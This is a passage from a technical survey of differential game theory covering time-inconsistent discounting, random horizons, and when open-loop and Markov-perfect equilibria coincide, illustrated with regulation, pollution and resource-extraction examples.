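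### Zero-sum games with changing discount rates

Huang and Wei (2026), in *Infinite-Horizon Non-Autonomous Zero-Sum Stochastic Recursive Differential Games and HJBI Equations*, study endless games with random shocks in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The dynamics, the payoffs and the discount rate can all change with the date, provided the discount rate never falls below some positive number ρ₀. They prove that the value of the game is a function W(t, x) of the date and the state, and that it is the only bounded solution of the corresponding HJB equation. (There are in general two such functions, depending on which player can react to the other, and under a standard condition they coincide.)

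Their proof ends the game at a date T, with zero payoff afterwards. The error in the value at any date up to S is at most a constant times e^(−ρ₀(T−S)), so the value of the finite game approaches that of the endless one as T grows. They also note that the accumulated discount factor, which falls from 1 to 0, can be used to measure time, so that the endless game fits into a finite interval.

If nothing depends on the date, Huang and Wei recover the stationary case by applying the earlier shift argument to the unique value function instead of to the rules. Their argument relies on the zero-sum structure, so it does not apply to the regulation example.

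*Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Recursive Differential Games with Jumps* (Luo, Wei and Wen, 2026) uses no discount rate and assumes that the forces moving the state, and the state's influence on payoffs, fade so quickly that their total over all time is finite. The state then settles at a random limit, and the players receive a final payoff that depends on it. The later the game starts, the closer its value is to this final payoff, because less can still happen. Autonomous dynamics cannot meet the assumption unless the state never moves, since a constant force has an infinite total.

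### Discounting by date or by delay

If t in the weight 1/(1 + t) is the calendar date rather than the delay from the present, year 11 counts eleven twelfths as much as year 10, whether the player compares them in year 0 or in year 10. A plan that is best in year 0 therefore remains best later, but it generally depends on the date. A random end date always gives weights of this kind. If S(t) is the probability that the game lasts until date t, then a game that has reached t lasts until a later date s with probability S(s)/S(t). The ratio of these probabilities for two later dates does not depend on t.

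If t is instead the delay from the present, this fraction falls to one half when year 10 arrives. The problem does not depend on the calendar date, but the player in year 10 no longer wants to carry out the plan made in year 0. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, credit Robert Strotz with the result that, among weights that depend on the delay, only exponential ones avoid this inconsistency.

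They give two reasons to study other weights. Psychological experiments suggest that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and a government that adds up the welfare of living and unborn generations can have a declining discount rate even if every individual's rate is constant. The same can happen in any group. Suppose a couple gives equal weight to one partner who discounts at 0.1 per year and another who discounts at 0.5. Their joint weight on a delay of s years is

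D(s) = ½e^(−0.1s) + ½e^(−0.5s).

The joint discount rate is 0.3 for short delays and approaches 0.1 for long ones, because the impatient partner gives almost no weight to the distant future. Two players with different constant rates thus have consistent preferences individually, but not when they decide together in this way. *Present-Biased Lobbyists in Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Lazrak, Wang and Yong, 2023) cites a result by Jackson and Yariv that almost any rule for collective decisions produces such inconsistency.

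### A game between present and later selves

A player who foresees these reversals and cannot commit has to treat its later selves as other players. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006) analyse this game in *Being serious about non-commitment* for a saver or government with capital k, output f(k) and consumption c, so that k̇ = f(k) − c. The self at date t wants to maximise ∫ₜ^∞ D(s − t)u(c(s)) ds.

In continuous time, the consumption of a single instant has no effect on capital. Ekeland and Lazrak therefore let each self control a short stretch of length ε, assume that all later selves follow the rule σ(k), and let ε go to zero. If V(k) is the value of following σ forever, consuming c during the short stretch changes the self's total by

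ε·[u(c) − u(σ(k)) + V′(k)(σ(k) − c)].

The rule σ is an equilibrium if no c makes this positive at any k, which requires u′(σ(k)) = V′(k). The value function then satisfies

−∫₀^∞ D′(s)u(c(s)) ds = max over c of { u(c) + V′(k)(f(k) − c) },

where c(s) is consumption after a delay of s on the path that starts from k. With D(s) = e^(−ρs), the left side is ρV(k), and the equation is the usual HJB equation. With any other weight, the left side applies a different discount rate to each delay and therefore depends on the whole future path. That path in turn depends on V′ at every state it passes through. This non-local term makes the equation much harder to solve. Ekeland and Lazrak report a general existence result only for dates close to a fixed end and for functions that equal their power series.

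If f does not depend on the date, a later self who resets the clock faces the same problem as the first self. Ekeland and Lazrak prove that any smooth V(k) that solves the stationary equation gives an equilibrium even when deviations can depend on the date. They also note that "a stationary problem may have non-stationary equilibria". The drifting gains in the regulation example show that this can also happen with several players and constant discount rates.

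The regulation example also shows how differently date and delay affect the rules. Let both players apply the rate 0.1 to the next 10 units of time and 0.6 to everything beyond, counted from whatever the present date is. If both use a constant gain h, the state decays at the rate m = 2h − 2.05, and the equilibrium condition is

h = (1 + h²)·∫₀^∞ D(s)e^(−2ms) ds.

The solution is a gain of 1.549, to three decimals, because the state has practically vanished by the time the discount rate rises, 10 units from now. The gain is the same at every date because the rise always lies 10 units ahead. When the rate rose to 0.6 at a particular date, the gain fell to 1.404 as that date approached.

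### A player who commits at date 0

A player who could bind all later selves would follow a plan that depends on the date. Ekeland and Lazrak compare the two cases for savings that earn a constant interest rate, with u(c) = ln c. The equilibrium rule is to spend the constant fraction 1/H of wealth per year, where H = ∫₀^∞ D(s) ds. A player who commits at date 0 spends the fraction

D(t) / ∫ₜ^∞ D(s) ds

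at date t. For the couple above, H = 6, so in equilibrium they spend 16.7% of their wealth per year forever. If they could commit, they would also start at 16.7%, but reduce their spending rate to 11.1% by year 5 and 10.1% by year 10. In year 5, however, they would rather start the plan again from the beginning, at 16.7%.

The plan depends on the date because the commitment is made at date 0, not because the environment changes. Naive players, who make a new plan at every moment and carry out only its first step, also spend 16.7% forever, although they keep expecting to save more later. Ekeland and Lazrak point out that the naive and equilibrium rules coincide because utility is logarithmic. In general, the naive rule is not an equilibrium.

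### A range of possible steady states

With a constant discount rate ρ, capital settles where its marginal return f′(k) equals ρ. Other weights no longer determine a single steady state. Suppose that, near a steady state, any extra capital disappears at the rate m because later selves consume some of it. They then consume f′ + m per year for every extra unit of capital. Saving one more unit now is worth exactly what it costs if

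(f′ + m)·∫₀^∞ D(s)e^(−ms) ds = 1.

Ekeland and Lazrak derive this condition in 2006. For D(s) = e^(−ρs), it reduces to f′ = ρ for every m. For the couple's weights, it becomes

f′ = (0.1 + 0.6m) / (0.6 + 2m),

which rises from 0.167 when m is close to zero to 0.3 when m is very large. If later selves quickly consume any extra capital, saving benefits only the near future, which the couple discount at 0.3, so they stop saving while the return on capital is still high. If later selves preserve the extra capital, more of the benefit falls in the distant future, and saving pays even at a lower return. With output k^0.3, the steady state could be any capital stock between 1 and 2.3.

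Another of their examples is a planner who discounts at the rate ρ but ignores everything more than T years ahead. The steady-state return on capital must then lie between ρ and ρ + 1/T. With ρ = 0.03 and T = 20, it lies between 3% and 8%. As T grows, the range shrinks toward ρ.

The condition is only necessary, so it leaves open whether an equilibrium exists for each of these steady states. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) prove that a continuum of them occurs in a growth model with overlapping generations, where the government's weights are a mixture of two exponentials. The proof uses smooth rules, so the multiplicity does not depend on jumps. They attribute the multiplicity to successive governments' failure to coordinate their expectations. If the governments could agree on one of these equilibria, they would choose the one with the highest steady capital stock. When the government's discount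 rate equals that of individuals, the range of steady states shrinks to a single point.

*Non-constant discounting in continuous time* (Karp, 2007) derives an equation for the equilibrium differently, by starting from discrete periods and letting their length go to zero. An earlier version (Karp, 2004) calculates bounds on the possible steady states, ranks the equilibria by welfare, and relates each equilibrium to the unique equilibrium of a problem with a constant discount rate.

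### Several players, random ends and no last self

With a fixed end date, one can find an equilibrium between selves by working backward from the last self, but an endless problem has no last self. Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, get around this by assuming that the discount weights are exactly exponential for all delays longer than some T₀. From t + T₀ on, the self at date t faces an ordinary discounted problem, whose value serves as the final payoff of a time-inconsistent problem of length T₀. They justify the assumption on the grounds that people become rational after a long time. The method depends on this assumption, which experiments on short delays cannot confirm.

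When several players discount by delay, each player's present self plays against the other players and against all later selves. The oil field remains easy to solve. If both firms use the weights D(s) and the concessions survive until date t with probability S(t), each firm pumps x/H(t), where

H(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ D(s − t)·S(s)/S(t) ds.

If the risk of ending is constant, H is constant whatever the form of D, so the firms use a stationary rule. If the risk changes over time, their rule depends on the date. *Non-Constant Discounting in Differential Games with Random Duration* (Marín-Solano and Shevkoplyas, 2010) combines non-constant discounting with a random end date in this way. It compares naive and sophisticated players, with and without cooperation, and illustrates the results with a nonrenewable resource and logarithmic utility. *Non-constant discounting and differential games with random time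 horizon* (Marín-Solano and Shevkoplyas, 2011) derives the dynamic programming equation for general time-inconsistent preferences.

Their work builds on older studies of random end dates. Petrosyan and Murzov derived the equation for zero-sum games with a random end in 1966, and Petrosyan and Shevkoplyas studied cooperative games with a random end in 2000. More recently, *Two-player zero-sum stochastic differential games with random horizon* (Ferreira, Pinheiro and Pinheiro, 2019) treats zero-sum games whose state is also subject to random shocks.

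Lazrak and colleagues solve a game with a fixed end date in which two lobbyists, one for and one against a wind farm, try to influence the farm's final output. Both discount by delay, with the same weights. The equilibrium rules have gains that change over time, as in other games with an end date. In their numerical results, strategic behaviour makes lobbying more intense but does not lead to overshooting. They stress that their methods apply only to zero-sum games. The methods would not apply even if the lobbyists differed only in how they discounted, because their payoffs would no longer sum to zero.

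## Rules that depend only on the date

An open-loop plan is also a Markov rule that, at any given date, prescribes the same action in every state. Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero (2018), in *Stochastic differential games for which the open-loop equilibrium is subgame perfect*, call such a rule degenerate. Plans can form a Nash equilibrium, and in some classes of games that equilibrium is Markov perfect. In most games it is not, because the planned action is no longer optimal once the state leaves its predicted path.

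### Open-loop plans in the regulation example

Suppose the two regulators choose complete plans at date 0 and cannot revise them. Let the state decay as x₀e^(−mt), with m still unknown. If the state is slightly higher than planned at some date, the rival does not react, so the excess grows at the rate 2. Added up over all later dates, it costs a player x/(m − 2) per unit. Each player raises their effort until its marginal cost, u_i, equals this amount, so u_i = x/(m − 2). The efforts must also add up to (m + 2)x, since otherwise the state would not decay at the rate m. Together these conditions give m² = 6, so m ≈ 2.449 and

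u_i(t) = 2.225·x₀e^(−2.449t).

Starting from x₀ = 1, each player's cost is 0.607, compared with 0.774 in the Markov-perfect equilibrium with equal gains and 0.604 under a contract. The plans' cost is so close to the contract's because neither player can count on the other to make up for a lack of effort.

Long, Shimomura and Takahashi (1997), in *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games*, recall that open-loop equilibria are time-consistent, meaning that if everyone has followed their plan so far, nobody wants to abandon it. In the example, the state at date 1 is 0.086, and what remains of the two plans is the open-loop equilibrium that starts from 0.086. *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (2014) states the same property for discrete-time games and calls it weak time consistency.

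Suppose a shock at date 1 raises the state by 0.1. If both players keep to their plans, the deviation grows at rate 2 and reaches 5.5 by date 3. Player 1 would do much better by adding 4.236 times the deviation to the planned effort. This is the lone regulator's gain, and it is optimal here because player 2's plan does not respond to the shock. The plans are therefore not best replies from the disturbed state. The same is true if the disturbance comes from a player who slackened for a while. Long and colleagues conclude that open-loop equilibria are credible only if all players can commit at the start.

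### When a plan is Markov perfect

If the rivals' plans don't depend on the state, each player faces a one-player problem, in which the best plan does as well as the best rule. Plans are therefore Markov perfect if, from every date and state, the rest of each plan is a best reply to the rest of the other players' plans. In particular, the same plans must be an equilibrium from every state at date 0. The plans in the regulation example fail this condition because they depend on the starting state x₀.

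Because of time consistency, the plans are usually also an equilibrium from later dates. From any state x at date t, we can follow the dynamics backwards under the plans to date 0. If this leads to a permitted starting state, the plans are an equilibrium from that state, so their remainder is an equilibrium from x at date t.

### Games that are linear in the state

The condition holds when the state enters both the dynamics and the payoffs linearly and separately from the actions. Let

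ẋ = Ax + f(u), with running payoffs a_i x + h_i(u)

and a discount rate r greater than A. One more unit of the state today becomes e^(As) units after s years, so its total worth to player i is b_i = a_i/(r − A). This worth depends neither on the state nor on anybody's actions. Valuing the starting state and everything the players add to it later in this way gives

J_i = b_i x₀ + ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [b_i f(u(t)) + h_i(u(t))] dt.

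Boucekkine and colleagues build their solution method on this formula. The starting state appears only in a separate term that no player can influence, and the integral splits into one static game for each date. If the players play a Nash equilibrium of the static game on every date, their plans are an equilibrium from every starting state. The plans are then Markov perfect, provided that no constraint restricts the state.

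If nothing in the game depends on the date, the static game is the same on every date. Boucekkine and colleagues infer that the equilibrium is constant and therefore stationary. This follows only if the static game has a single equilibrium. Suppose two firms earn more whenever they use the same technical standard, A or B. Both firms using A in even years and B in odd years is then also a Markov-perfect equilibrium, although the game is autonomous.

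A pollution game with linear damage illustrates the usual case. Two countries emit into a stock with ẋ = u₁ + u₂ − 0.2x, and country i receives u_i − ½u_i² − 0.15x per year, discounted at rate 0.1. One more unit of pollution lowers a country's total discounted payoff by 0.15/(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.5, so each emits 0.5 at every stock level and date. The stock approaches 5. A country has no reason to react to its neighbour's emissions, because a larger stock does not make further pollution more harmful.

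With an end date and no final payoff, a unit of pollution does harm only for the time τ that remains. Its cost falls to 0.5(1 − e^(−0.3τ)), and each country emits

u_i = 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.3τ).

Emissions are 0.61 with five years left, 0.87 with one year left and 1 at the end. They depend on the date but not on the stock, and the equilibrium is still Markov perfect.

### Uniqueness and its limits

The constant rule is the only equilibrium of the endless pollution game among affine rules, meaning rules of the form ℓx + w, as long as payoffs remain finite. If the neighbour emits ℓx + w, the stock grows or shrinks at a different rate, but the game is still linear in the stock, so the best reply is again a constant. In equilibrium, both countries must therefore ignore the stock. Boucekkine and colleagues prove a result of this kind for affine rules with bounded coefficients that may change over time.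 Their theorem assumes that actions enter the dynamics linearly, that each player's payoff from actions is strictly concave and depends only on that player's own actions, and that there are no constraints.

Other rules can still form equilibria. The equation for a common rule from the section on nonlinear equilibria becomes

(3φ − 1 − 0.2x)·φ′ = 0.3(φ − 0.5).

The constant φ = 0.5 solves it, as do curves that start with emissions between 0 and 0.083 at x = 0 and rise towards 0.5. If emissions cannot be negative, these curves are equilibria too. Under the lowest curve, the pollution stock moves from any positive level to 4.5 instead of 5, because extra pollution makes the neighbour emit more and so does each country more harm.

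### Two environmental models

The climate model of Boucekkine and colleagues has two countries, a global north and a global south. Each country's welfare falls in proportion to the stock of greenhouse gases. They defend this assumption as an approximation because warming rises less than proportionally with the stock, while damage rises more than proportionally with warming. The north can also pay to improve the south's productivity and its technology for removing emissions. The best available production technology changes over time for reasons outside the model, so the game is not autonomous and the equilibrium can depend on the date, but it does not depend on the stock. With logarithmic utility, the north consumes more than is socially optimal, and so does the south unless the technological gap between them is too large. The south receives too little help with emission removal and invests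 too little in it.

In *A dynamic theory of spatial externalities*, several regions share a circle, and the state is the distribution of pollution around it. Pollution spreads along the circle and decays, and each region suffers in proportion to the pollution on its own territory. The solution again uses the harm done by a unit of pollutant. Let α_j(x) be the total harm to region j, over all places and dates, from a unit released at point x. Without spreading, α_j(x) would be the local damage divided by the sum of the discount rate and the decay rate. With spreading, it is lower near a border because neighbours bear part of the harm, so regions emit more there.

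The game has exactly one open-loop equilibrium. It is constant over time and does not depend on the initial pollution, so it is also a stationary Markov-perfect equilibrium. If the regions cannot clean up pollution, it is the only equilibrium in stationary affine rules that never lower emissions when pollution rises. This last restriction is substantial because it excludes regions that would emit less when their air gets worse.

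### Other games with perfect plans

The state can also drop out of the players' decisions when it multiplies everything they care about. Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero discuss an example due to Fershtman in which x is the probability that some event, say a rival invention, has already happened. Player i earns ℓ_i(u) before the event and ε_i after it, and the probability rises at the rate ẋ = f(u)(1 − x). The value function has the form ψ_i(t)(1 − x) + ζ_i(t), so each player maximises

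(1 − x)·[ℓ_i(u) − ψ_i(t)f(u)].

The factor 1 − x does not change which action is best. The players can therefore fix their research budgets in advance and follow them until someone succeeds.

Reinganum (1982), in *A class of differential games*, found a class in which the feedback equilibrium depends only on time. In these games, the state x enters payoffs through a factor e^(ax) and does not affect its own rate of change. Raising the starting state by 1 multiplies every payoff by e^a, which does not change how players rank their strategies. Mehlmann (1993), in *Markov equilibria in perfect differential games*, describes Fershtman's general test, which checks whether a change of the state variable can turn the game from any starting state into the game from one fixed state.

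The test does not supply the value functions. Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero give conditions on the dynamics and payoffs of finite-horizon games under which these functions have the form V_i = ψ_i h_i(x) + ζ_i, where ψ_i and ζ_i depend only on the date along the equilibrium. Their conditions also allow random shocks to the state, which is surprising because a player who cannot predict the state would normally want to observe it. The theorem assumes that a system of nonlinear differential equations has a solution, and they note that this is not trivial.

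Linearity in the state does not guarantee that open-loop and feedback equilibria coincide if a player can choose when to act. Sadana, Reddy and Zaccour (2020), in *Open-loop and feedback Nash equilibrium in scalar linear-state differential games*, study a game with an end date, which could describe a firm and a hacker. The firm acts continuously, while the hacker makes the state jump at certain moments. If these moments are fixed in advance, the two equilibria coincide. If the hacker chooses them, there is at most one attack in the open-loop equilibrium, but there can be two in the feedback equilibrium. Attack timing depends on both players' costs and payoffs in the open-loop equilibrium, but only on the hacker's in the feedback equilibrium.

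### One path from many rules

Let x*(t) and u*(t) be the state and a player's effort along an equilibrium path. The player can produce the same effort with any rule of the form

u = u*(t) + k·(x − x*(t)).

On the path, the bracket is zero, so the slope k has no effect. A player who expects no disturbance is therefore indifferent between all values of k, including k = 0, which is the open-loop plan.

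The rival is not indifferent. In the regulation example, if player 2 works slightly less than planned, the state rises above its path, and player 1 now responds with k units of effort per unit of excess. The excess grows at the rate 2 − k instead of 2, so it costs player 2 only x/(m − 2 + k) per unit. If k is positive, player 2 has less reason to work, and the original plans are no longer an equilibrium. If both players use the same slope, a new equilibrium path follows from

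u* = c·x*, with c = 1/(m − 2 + k) and 2c = m + 2.

| Slope k of both rules | Effort per unit of x* | Decay rate m | Each player's cost from x₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.414 | 2.414 | 2.828 | 0.604 |
| 0 | 2.225 | 2.449 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 1.781 | 1.562 | 0.668 |
| 1.549 | 1.549 | 1.097 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 1.366 | 0.732 | 0.979 |

Every row gives a Nash equilibrium in Markov rules from x₀ = 1, as does every other slope below 3. The first row achieves the contract outcome because each player threatens to work less if the state rises above its path. But if both players carried out this threat after an actual disturbance, the deviation would grow at the rate 2.83, and either player would rather push the state back toward its path.

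Markov perfection excludes such threats because it requires a best reply from every state. The best-reply formula from the section on linear-quadratic games also gives the best slope against a rival with slope k, which equals k only when k = 1.549. The effort per unit of x* is then also 1.549, so the terms with x* cancel, leaving the stationary rule u = 1.549x. This is the only Markov perfect equilibrium among those with a common constant slope.

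In any differential game with smooth rules, let p_i be the value to player i of one more unit of the state. Along an equilibrium path with interior actions, it follows

ṗ_i = r_i p_i − ∂L_i/∂x − p_i·∂f/∂x − Σ_{j≠i} (∂L_i/∂u_j + p_i·∂f/∂u_j)·∂φ_j/∂x.

The last sum is the effect of the rivals' reactions, and it is zero if they follow plans that depend only on the date. It is also zero in a two-player zero-sum game, because the bracket measures the effect of the rival's action on player i. This is minus its effect on the rival, which is zero at the rival's best action. Similarly, *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) shows that if a discrete-time zero-sum game has an open-loop equilibrium and a strongly unique feedback equilibrium, both produce the same path.

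In other games, the direction of the rivals' reactions matters. *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games* compares the two equilibria for a widely used class of games and finds that state-based rules can make competition stronger or weaker, depending on whether the players' actions are substitutes or complements in this dynamic sense. The two equilibria need not both exist, since *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (2016) gives one game with only an open-loop equilibrium and another with only a feedback equilibrium.

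### Rivals' reactions as extra discounting

Long and colleagues study games in which the reaction term acts like a higher discount rate. Suppose two firms extract a resource with ṡ = −c₁ − c₂, and each receives c_i^(1/4) per year, discounted at r = 0.05. If both follow plans that depend only on the date, the value of a unit left in the ground must rise at 5% a year. If the rival instead extracts a share γ of the stock each year, it takes part of every unit a firm leaves behind, so the value of a unit must rise at the rate r + γ.

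With these payoffs, the value of a unit rises at three quarters of the rate at which extraction falls. In the Markov-perfect equilibrium in linear rules, extraction falls at the rate 2γ, so 1.5γ = 0.05 + γ and γ = 0.1. Each firm extracts 10% of the stock a year, and half of it is gone after 3.5 years. In the open-loop equilibrium, each firm extracts 3.3% a year, and half of the stock is gone after 10.4 years. If the discount rate were 0.15, the open-loop equilibrium would follow the same path as the Markov-perfect one does at 0.05.

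The general result covers games with one state variable in which doubling the state and all actions doubles the rate of change of the state. Each player's payoff must be concave, homogeneous of a degree between 0 and 1, and dependent only on the state and the player's own action. The players can differ in their payoffs and discount rates. If c_j = γ_j s is a Markov-perfect equilibrium with no binding constraints, its path is an open-loop equilibrium of the same game with player i's discount rate raised by

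−Σ_{j≠i} γ_j·∂f/∂c_j,

subject to the usual condition on the distant future. This is the sum of the rivals' extraction shares in a common resource. The table for the regulation example follows the same pattern, although its quadratic costs fall outside the theorem: the path for slope 1.549 is also the open-loop path of a game with a discount rate of 1.549.

Long and colleagues also prove a converse. In the example, the open-loop path is the path of a Markov-perfect equilibrium for firms with a discount rate of 0.017. The converse helps with computation because open-loop equilibria are usually easier to find. Another version of the result changes the stock's decay rate instead of the discount rate. If the resource also decayed by 40% a year, firms with the original discount rate would extract 10% of it a year in the open-loop equilibrium.

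They suggest that a government could make open-loop behaviour credible by keeping the players from observing the stock. In the example, this would raise each firm's total payoff by 14%, to the cooperative level. It would work only if the firms could not infer the stock from their own extraction, for example from rising costs.

### How far the two equilibria can diverge

*To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) bounds the difference between the two kinds of equilibrium in linear-quadratic games with finitely many periods. Each player controls their own state, as a driver controls a car, but their cost can depend on every player's state.

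Under open-loop plans, a driver cannot influence where the other cars go, so the driver's choice depends only on how the cost changes with the driver's own position. Under feedback rules, it also depends on how the cost changes with the other cars' positions, because those cars respond to the driver. In player i's cost matrix Q_i, the rows for player i's own state describe the first effect, and the remaining rows describe the second. Chiu and colleagues set the remaining rows to zero, solve the feedback Riccati equations with the reduced matrices, and prove that the solution is the open-loop equilibrium of the original game. If the reduction leaves the feedback gains unchanged, the two equilibria follow the same path from every starting state.

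If the gains do change, the difference depends on

ε = max over i of ‖Q̃_i − Q_i‖,

where Q̃_i is the reduced matrix. Starting from an error of ε in the last period, they work backwards and bound how much the gains can change in each earlier period, provided that the error does not become too large along the way. They tested this calculation on a game with two players and ten periods by slightly changing the cost matrices. The bound stayed close to the actual change in the gains in the last few periods but was much too large near the start. It is therefore most informative for short games in which players care little about the others' states. It does not apply to the regulation example, where both players move the same state.

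Some games fall between the open-loop and feedback cases because only some players see the state, or because players see it only at certain dates. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats open-loop and feedback equilibria as the two ends of this range and applies its framework to linear-quadratic games.
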